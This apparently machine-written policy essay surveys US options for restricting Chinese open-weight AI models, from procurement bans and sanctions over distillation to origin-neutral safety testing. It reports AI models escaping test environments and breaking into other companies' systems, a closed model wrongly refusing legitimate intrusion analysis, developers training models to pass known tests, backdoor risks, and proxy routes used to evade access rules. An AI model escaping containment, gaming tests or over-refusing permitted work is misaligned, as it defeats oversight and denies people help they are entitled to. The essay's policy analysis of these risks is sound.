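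Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) predicts that defence contractors and their suppliers will have to certify that they comply. A false certificate could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly deceives it. "Knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a contractor has a reason to ask what its tools contain. An honest contractor whose supplier lied would be in a much stronger position.

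Smalley reports that the House committees want to bar Chinese models from all federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban would require powers beyond procurement rules, because many electricity and water companies are not federal contractors. Taiwan's restrictions on DeepSeek already cover critical infrastructure.

### A defence contractor with a coding tool built on Kimi

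Suppose a company writes logistics software for the US Army with Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The example is realistic, since Cotton wrote that large defence contractors use Anysphere's Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. But Cursor also offers American models, so not all its users rely on Kimi.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it catch the Kimi-based tool? | What if the tool used DeepSeek? |
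|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, automatic ban | In force | No | Probably, though the law does not mention derivatives |
| Section 1532, optional guidance | Available to the defence secretary | Only if the secretary acts and the guidance covers derivatives | Unnecessary for DeepSeek's own models |
| Section 6604 | In force for intelligence agencies | No | No; this is Army work |
| DHS order | In force for civilian agencies | No | Not for the Army, but it could for a civilian customer |
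| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Not passed | No | Unlikely; it names the app and government systems |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not passed | Only if the list includes the model and the ban reaches contractors' computers | The same |
| House proposal on contract work | Recommendation | Yes, if it covers derivatives | Yes, on the same condition |

No federal rule on this list clearly applies to the contractor today. The defence secretary could change that under existing law, but there is no public sign that this has happened. In July, Cotton described the Pentagon's ban as covering DeepSeek and asked the administration to extend it to other Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

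Any extension would raise the question of when a derivative stops counting as Chinese, as a disclosure rule would. A ban on models "developed by" Chinese companies might miss Composer 2, because Anysphere developed it, using Moonshot's weights.

If the Army banned Kimi tomorrow, the contractor could switch its programmers to another model in a few days, but the code Kimi had already written would still be in the Army's software. A procurement rule aimed at insecure code would therefore need to require a review of that code as well as a change of model.

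### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department also excludes Chinese weights from products it helps American companies sell abroad. In April 2026 it invited groups of companies to apply to its American AI Exports Program with complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The chosen groups may get faster export licences, priority for federal financing and help with promotion. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

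A package can't include open-weight models developed by Chinese companies, or any model whose intellectual property a Chinese company owns. The American-owned company responsible for the model may fine-tune someone else's weights, but not those of Qwen or Kimi. Whether Composer 2 would qualify is again unclear, because an American company developed it from Chinese weights.

The programme is stricter about models than about hardware. A package may include some hardware from a Chinese supplier if the applicants describe it, but Chinese weights are excluded even if they run entirely on American servers. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy than as data protection. The department encourages applicants to target countries that are choosing between American and Chinese technology, and a package built around Qwen would help Alibaba win users there.

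Companies can still export products that contain Qwen, but without the programme's help. The exclusion is therefore much milder than a ban, though it may persuade a company that sells both at home and abroad to use an American model from the start.

### Does running the model at home remove the risk?

Most of the bans respond to the risk of official data reaching China. Stephanie Foster, who issued the Australian direction, cited DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the possibility that a foreign government could demand the data. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025) lists what DeepSeek's service collects, including users' prompts, email addresses and keystroke patterns. An agency that runs the model's weights on its own isolated server sends none of this data to DeepSeek.

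Many of the bans are both too narrow and too broad for that purpose. They leave out other apps that send data to China, such as Moonshot's, and some may prohibit a local copy of R1 that sends nothing anywhere. The Czech exemption fits the data risk much better. A government could improve on it by prohibiting staff from sending official data to any AI service under Chinese control.

Some officials are also worried about the weights. The DHS order warns that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Cotton raises the possibility of backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in certain circumstances, and argues that audits provide limited assurance. Running a model locally would not remove a backdoor. But the DHS warning is only about what the models may contain, and according to Bot Mutiny, the security research in the order examined DeepSeek's iPhone app,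 so any flaws it found are not evidence of flaws in the weights.

A government can reasonably act on weaker evidence when it chooses its own tools than when it restricts everyone else's. An army that declines to use Kimi to write code for its networks gives up some savings, but it can buy another model, and a hidden flaw could do serious damage. The same precaution is harder to justify for a town archive that wants to use Qwen to transcribe old letters on a computer with no internet connection. Security researchers also need access to the weights, because an agency has to run a Chinese model to find out whether it has a backdoor.

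## The case for barring models from adversary nations

Rules for government systems don't stop Airbnb from running Qwen or programmers from downloading Kimi. Some American politicians want to restrict private use too, though few have proposed a complete ban. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, came closest with a bill in January 2025 to prohibit imports of Chinese AI. Senator Tom Cotton wants to stop all federal contractors from using Chinese models. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash, would also keep the models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Trump administration officials have considered several measures that could have much the same effect as a ban.

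### The comparison with Huawei

Moolenaar and Garbarino write in the foreword to their November report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that "the United States has seen this movie before", referring to Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. American carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying from both companies after the 2012 warning because the equipment was cheap and worked. The chairmen believe Chinese AI models are at the stage Huawei was at in 2012, and that Congress can avoid repeating the $5 billion removal programme by acting now.

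Another argument for a binding rule, rather than more warnings, is that a company that chooses a cheap model keeps the savings while its customers and the country bear part of the risk. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money at the start.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker after the purchase. Network equipment needs parts and software updates, so a carrier that bought from Huawei had to keep dealing with Huawei. Kimi can run on an American server for years without any contact with Moonshot. Replacing a model can also be much easier than replacing a radio on a tower, as it would be for most of DoorDash's uses. The chairmen's better point is that a company may not know it has a model to replace.

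### Developers who answer to Beijing

The chairmen argue that when a company adopts a model, it also takes on the priorities and choices of the people who trained it, and that increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing". Chinese law gives this argument some support, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. If officials asked Moonshot to hide a weakness in its next model, it might be unable to refuse.

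Cotton's warning about backdoors is an argument for judging models by their origin. If auditors can't reliably find a hidden behaviour, a clean test result doesn't prove much, and the buyer has to decide whether to trust the developer. But this reasoning shows only that China could plant a backdoor. It doesn't show whether tests have found dangerous behaviour in the current models.

The chairmen also see a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its title of trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen cite an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".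 They write that Chinese developers are losing large sums and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going. Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 looks to them like the start of the next phase, when the developers begin to charge. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

But Beijing, like Washington, can't recall weights that Americans have already downloaded. Beijing could only withhold the next version or let Moonshot charge more for it. A company that relied on Kimi would then have to keep an ageing model or switch to another. The harm would depend on the alternatives, and the committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

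Senator Tom Cotton is concerned about which country gains influence when others depend on its models, not about dependence in general. In *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), a letter to the commerce secretary, he says he wants customers around the world to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies".

### The distillation charge and China's reply

Supporters of restrictions also accuse Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights to do this.

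Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They then trained a Qwen model further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it.

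On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched routes when a provider blocked them. The agencies believe that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

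The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the scale at which these companies use it and to their evasion of access rules. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model misleading, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. This matters for the argument about competition because a developer that copies the results of expensive research can charge less than the company that paid for it.

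Some of the detail in the advisory can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have been thinking of later updates to DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't refute the general charge, but the model-by-model lists warrant caution. The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that they alleged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, not that it directed it.

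Nobody has shown how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The number of tokens taken doesn't show how much distillation helped. If a company had taken 10 billion tokens, for example, that would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small set of worked solutions from a better model can teach a skill that a much larger number of web pages doesn't.

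China replied the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Ministry of Commerce had argued in an earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them.

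China is right that the technique is standard, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. But this doesn't answer the allegation about proxies and fraudulent accounts. The ministry came closest to answering it when it complained that American companies impose unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a company that does this may be breaking a contract. It is less clear whether the company is also stealing intellectual property. Chinese officials were more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against real theft but made no specific commitments.

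Even if every allegation is true, a ban on using Chinese models would be an odd punishment. It wouldn't stop anyone in China from sending questions to Claude. It would also cost the Chinese developers little when their American users pay them nothing, as was the case with DoorDash and Airbnb. American developers can defend themselves more directly. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

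### What OpenAI and Anthropic told policymakers

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied much of the early evidence for the distillation charge. Executives from both companies told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation activity from China, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that both companies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

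OpenAI has taken different positions on restrictions. In March 2025, in comments to the White House on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. It recommended that the countries closest to the United States ban Chinese models that create privacy and security risks. In July 2026, it signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies against "premature restrictions" on open weights, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. The positions are compatible if OpenAI means to exempt American open models, but the letter made it harder to present OpenAI as a supporter of a crackdown.

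Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post on 27 July that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He did call for measures to slow China's AI development and for mandatory safety tests of all models, open and closed, before release. These tests could still keep a Chinese model off the American market if its developer refused them.

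An anonymous source, however, told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source didn't name the labs, and "allies" is vague enough that Amodei's denial could also be true. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Those labs would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared, which is a reason to check their evidence independently rather than dismiss it.

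### What each legal measure would prohibit

Hawley's bill has the widest reach. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban both imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China and exports of AI technology to China, starting 180 days after becoming law. Its definition of technology includes chips, hard drives and operating systems made for AI, so the ban would cover much more than models.

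Anyone who willfully broke the import or export ban could face the criminal penalties in export control law. The maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Hawley's AI bill proposes jail for downloading Chinese AI models*. Other violations could bring civil penalties.

The bill would also forbid Americans from doing AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. A company that did so could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose their federal contracts and grants, and non-citizens could be deported. Another section would bar Americans from investing in or lending to Chinese AI companies linked to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

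The bill doesn't specify whether downloading a file counts as importing it, though journalists assumed it does. Nor does it prohibit running a model that is already in the country. A company that downloaded Qwen on day 179 could apparently keep using it, and an American who copied the file from that company a year later might not be importing anything. The export ban could cause trouble for American developers who publish weights, since people in China can download those too. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) criticised the bill within two weeks as likely to harm the American lead it is meant to protect. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

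The Commerce Department already has a more flexible power over supply chains. A 2019 executive order lets the secretary prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. Using the technology can count as a transaction. In June 2024 the department used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States and updating copies already there, but it didn't penalise people who kept using the software. A rule for Kimi could similarly stop hosts from selling access without restricting private copies. The department drafted rules aimed at Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025 but hasn't published them, so it isn't known which uses they would have covered.

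Placing a developer on the Entity List restricts what Americans export to it, not what they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and in September 2026 anyone could still download the weights of its newest model. That is at odds with a source's claim to Axios that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Listing does make it harder for a developer to obtain American chips and software, and it may persuade cautious companies to avoid its models anyway.

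Sanctions for distillation would penalise companies that improperly copied American models and leave other Chinese developers unaffected. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill directing the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that do such copying, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Officials would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, which lets the president freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. If Moonshot were sanctioned under that law, an American host that pays it for a Kimi K3 licence would have to stop.

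| Measure | What it would mainly prohibit | Copies already in the United States | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | Importing Chinese AI, and joint research with Chinese organisations | Apparently still usable | Not passed |
| Supply-chain rule | Whatever transactions the Commerce Department specifies | Could be covered | Drafted in 2025, not issued |
| Entity List | Exports to the developer without a licence | Not directly affected | Z.ai listed; no listings over distillation by mid-October |
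| Sanctions for distillation | Business with the named company | Unclear | Proposed |

Each measure also has legal and practical limits, particularly when the government tries to apply it to a free download.

### From the 2025 drafts to December 2026

Administration officials considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios' anonymous sources: the Entity List, the supply-chain rules, an order making hosts liable for security breaches, and a public warning from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office about Chinese labs. Colleagues who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all four. The House select committee recommended in April 2025 that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*.

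On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, revived the debate over a ban by accusing groups based mainly in China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models through distillation. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies improved their defences. If so, part of the problem would shrink without a ban.

Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July and performed nearly as well as the best American models. By then some officials who had resisted restrictions, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and those most concerned about national security had gained influence. Within days, Axios reported that the administration was again considering steps that could amount to a ban. The technology companies' open letter followed on 24 July.

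In his letter of 29 July, Cotton asked for strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open models. He didn't ask the commerce secretary to stop companies from using Chinese models in private work. But he expected the contractor ban to create demand for American alternatives, and the ban would influence any company hoping for a federal contract.

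In August the White House settled a framework for testing advanced models before release, under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models to the government. The framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The government could still restrict Chinese models by other means. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that officials were still negotiating restrictions on those models separately, and the Entity List and supply-chain powers remained available.

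The security agencies' advisory in September looked like preparation for sanctions, but by 15 October Zhou had found no Entity List action over distillation and no comprehensive new policy on it. Instead, the administration tightened controls on chips, and the Department of Homeland Security removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The administration may have held back on distillation partly because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, though no official has given that reason.

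In December 2026 the United States had no general ban on Chinese models, and a private company could still download Kimi and build a product on it. One of Axios' sources described what was happening as "slower and more durable" than a ban, consisting of procurement rules, threats of Entity List designation and public pressure on companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, he wrote that the government could create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned that if the large cloud companies backed off too, startups would move to less reputable hosts.

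Informal government pressure is easy to adjust and avoids a court case over a formal ban, but companies find it hard to comply with. A bank can't tell which models or uses the government objects to, and there is no published rule for it to challenge or seek an exemption from. The most cautious companies, including those already running Chinese models carefully, will probably be the first to give them up.

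### Security, competition and safety

People who want to restrict Chinese models don't all want the same thing, and no single rule suits every aim.

If the worry is that Beijing could exploit a model, the developer's nationality matters even when the model passes every test. The rule should be strictest where a hidden flaw would do the most damage, such as in military software, power grids and banks. Cotton's proposal for contractors and the chairmen's for infrastructure both fit this reasoning. That concern gives little reason to stop a bookshop from using Qwen to write product descriptions.

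Hawley's stated aim is economic. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from his office, quotes him on "cutting China off from American ingenuity". That aim could justify restricting even a harmless model, because the complaint is about who profits from it. But a ban would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models, raising costs for startups such as Lindy long before it produced a cheaper American model. Sanctions on developers that distil, or public money for American open models, would serve the same aim with less harm to these companies.

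The chairmen also raise a safety problem. Z.ai's newest model can reportedly build complete cyberattacks on its own, and anyone can remove its safeguards. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American import ban would not have prevented those attacks, and criminals are unlikely to obey one. An American or French open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to the attacker, so a rule meant to prevent such attacks has to depend on what a model can do rather than where its developer is based.

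## The case for testing every model, whatever its origin

A rule based on what a model can do would treat Kimi K3 and an American model of similar ability alike. The plainest version of this idea is Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), an article in an online journal of national security law. It came out in August, while officials were discussing a ban, and its proposal has three steps:

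1. An assessor tests the model before deployment for cybersecurity risks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control.
2. A model that passes may enter the American market and one that fails may not, whether it comes from Moonshot or OpenAI.
3. Testing continues after deployment, and the model can lose its place on the market if later tests find a flaw that the first ones missed.

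Just Security leaves open who would assess the models. The assessor could be an industry body like FINRA, which regulates American brokers under government supervision, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, working with vetted auditors. A neutral international agency might eventually be better than either. Complaints about distillation would go to the International Trade Commission, which already handles imports that infringe intellectual property, so that safety tests would not be used to punish copying.

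Some industry leaders want something similar. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, proposes that developers at first voluntarily share their most capable models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country.

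Most official proposals would not require a model to pass any test, although Just Security describes a consensus between industry and government. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, but the developer could release it whatever the agency found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) relies on audits of large developers and on emergency orders. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

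### Regulating conduct instead

JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also opposes banning models by country of origin, but he wants the government to regulate "conduct, not code". The government would prosecute credential fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restrict some organisations' access to advanced chips, and choose which models it buys for itself. Private companies could keep running any published weights. He is also general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and startups benefit from cheap models.

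Both articles cite an incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. In this case, a model's country of origin was a poor guide to how dangerous it was, although GLM's compliance might be as useful to an attacker as it was to Hugging Face.

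The two approaches differ mainly in when the government acts. A law against misconduct works well against an identifiable company with assets, but it does little about an anonymous attacker who uses downloaded weights to break into a bank from abroad, and it applies only after the attempt. Testing comes earlier but burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Schnapper-Casteras supports shared evaluation standards with American allies but doesn't propose making market access depend on them.

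### Applying a test to weights published abroad

Unless Moonshot cooperates, American testers get a model's weights on the same day as everyone else. They can then run a "pre-deployment" test before American companies deploy the model, but only after its public release.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives the most complete plan for foreign models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the administration's voluntary review excludes open-weight models.

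| Question | Just Security | Thomas | MacCarthy | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits the model? | The developer, by implication | A domestic deployer, by implication | The developer, by implication | Nobody; the commerce secretary can act in an emergency |
| Who pays? | No answer | The public for the first test, the submitter for a retest | No answer | Large developers pay for their own audits |
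| Whom does a failing result bind? | Whoever offers the model in the US market, by implication | Deployers | Hubs and cloud companies | In an emergency, the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them |
| Does each derivative need a new test? | No answer | No; the deployer vouches for its changes | No answer | No; an order normally covers modified versions |
| What about copies already downloaded? | No answer | No direct answer | No direct answer | No direct answer |

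Thomas would make domestic deployers pay for compliance because a foreign developer that gives its weights away has no incentive to do so. But if every host had to commission its own test, the seven companies that sold K3 on its first day would each have paid for the same result. He therefore suggests a public registry of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense. His industry body would be funded separately by a charge on companies that supply computing power. Those companies would pass the charge on to their customers, so American hosts of Kimi would contribute even if Moonshot did not.

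The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to decide whom a test result binds. An emergency order would apply to anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. That might well include a host that has signed a licence agreement for K3, but probably not a company that merely downloaded the weights. The order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order that covers a derivative doesn't necessarily bind the person who made it, so a startup that independently fine-tuned a suspended model might still be free to use its version. Thomas avoids this problem by placing the duty directly on deployers.

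Testing every derivative is impossible. Qwen alone was gaining roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day by August 2026, so a laboratory that tested one every hour would still fall behind. Thomas proposes that the deployer declare, under penalty, that it has not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities. But a company could weaken a model's safeguards by accident and still make that declaration honestly. A short automatic retest after fine-tuning would make the declaration more useful, though it would miss some changes.

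Thomas's rule could apply to a copy that a company downloaded before the test result, because it prohibits deploying an unregistered model, however the company obtained it. It would not retrieve private copies. Thomas accepts that determined users will still get foreign models, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. This is plausible for volume, but the share of risk depends on the type of danger. A faulty model in a hospital's software is a business risk, but Amodei points out in his July post for Anthropic that people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

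### Who has to prove that a model is safe

A government can make a domestic developer produce evidence about its models' risks. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, large developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports and could question the developer. One enforcement option would let an agency prohibit further releases if this evidence was missing.

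If the developer is absent, someone else has to supply the evidence. A host or a government laboratory can learn a good deal from the weights alone. It can fine-tune away the safeguards and measure what the model can then do, which is harder for an outsider to do with a closed model. Testers are also assured of access once the weights are public, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists access to the leading companies' models as an unresolved problem for any new testing body. But a host can't show what the developer trained the model on, what the developer's internal tests found, or whether an employee planted a backdoor.

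Regulators writing origin-neutral rules therefore face a difficult choice about how much evidence to require from hosts. If hosts must provide everything a domestic developer would, no model from an uncooperative developer can qualify, so the rule bans those models in practice. If hosts need only provide results obtained from the weights, Moonshot's models will need less evidence to qualify than OpenAI's. The second option is better for ordinary uses, because the main dangers covered by the proposed tests are abilities that an outsider can at least try to measure. A power company could still refuse a model whose developer won't explain how it was made.

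The rule for untested models matters as much as the test. Thomas's registry bars companies from deploying an open-weight model until the supervisor has approved it, while the FRONTIER Act lets them use one until the commerce secretary finds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Such risks include a foreseeable danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The developer can demand a hearing on the secretary's order, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence for it. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding.

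Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so if a test takes three weeks, a registry would keep a typical model off the market for half of that period. Under the bill, companies could use the model during those three weeks, even if it turned out to be dangerous. Results can also be delayed after testing is finished. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months. A registry would have kept R1 off the market for all that time.

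Most proposals limit the delay by exempting less capable models, but their thresholds could miss some dangerous foreign models. Anthropic would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Thomas would begin at 10^26 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the lower compute figure and a thirtieth of the higher one. A company that distils a stronger model and releases the weights might stay below every threshold and still produce a dangerous model. Hassabis would instead use a model's scores on a set of benchmarks to decide whether it needs the full tests. This suits open weights better, since anyone can run the benchmarks without asking the developer about its computing power or income.

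### Objections to conditional access

Tests can miss hidden behaviour. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, so Hassabis wants the testing body to write its own secret tests and update them, perhaps every quarter. This would make cheating harder, but it wouldn't reliably expose a backdoor. An army would therefore still have reason to consider a model's origin, even if other buyers didn't.

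Testing also carries risks. MacCarthy reports that during a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after releasing the model. Researchers said Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. A body that tests every powerful model will need better containment than these testers had.

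Another objection is that a pass applies only to the original model, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can block a customer who does it. A more convincing answer is to test open weights with their safeguards removed. Warner's bill is consistent with this approach, since it covers any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. A proper test would also have to establish whether the answer was correct and how much it added to what the person could already find.

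This stricter test would be harder on open models than on closed ones, including American open models. A closed model might pass where an open model with identical abilities would fail, because the closed model's developer monitors every user. MacCarthy accepts this. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason why publication should exempt the model from tests that a closed one would face. Amodei argues that tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he hopes that new training methods will make them safer. If those methods fail, a neutral test, honestly applied, could exclude the most capable American open models just when Washington wants them to replace Chinese ones.

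The choice of criteria could also make the test less neutral than it looks. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes standards for models of every origin that would cover ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as security flaws, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. An American model would have little trouble with the ideological part. How a model treats Tiananmen Square matters in a history lesson, but it's a poor reason to keep the model out of a warehouse's stock system. The narrower test in *Regulate, Don't Ban* would leave out ideology.

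Certification would also be expensive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated process, while startups would struggle. All three companies have also helped shape the proposals. Public testing would remove much of the expense, and the same former official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models. Thomas would also give independent members a majority on his industry body's board, and have developers elect the industry members so that no company held a seat by right. Foreign developers would have no vote, which is normal for a national regulator, but a Chinese developer excluded by a board that includes its American competitors would have reason to doubt the result.

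ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* observes that it is also unclear why China would accept an American standards body. But according to Just Security, China already requires foreign and domestic developers to get approval before offering their models to the public. China's review concerns political content, so it is a precedent for setting conditions on market access but not for these particular tests. MacCarthy thinks access to the American market would give Washington leverage. Washington would have had little leverage over a developer whose American users paid nothing, but Moonshot now wants revenue from large hosts.

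Amodei concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included China. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes reciprocal agreements under which other countries would accept models approved in the United States. Thomas credits Google with identifying the durable solution, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals. That would return the burden of proof to the developer, which has the evidence. It would also require the US government to trust China's approval of Moonshot's Kimi, while US security agencies accuse Moonshot of using proxies to get round American companies' access rules.

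## The case for leaving weights open and competing

Another group opposes restricting published weights, wherever they come from, and wants to concentrate on making better American ones. Its members believe restrictions would hurt American companies more than they would protect anyone. They organised in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out and officials began discussing a ban.

### The letters of July 2026

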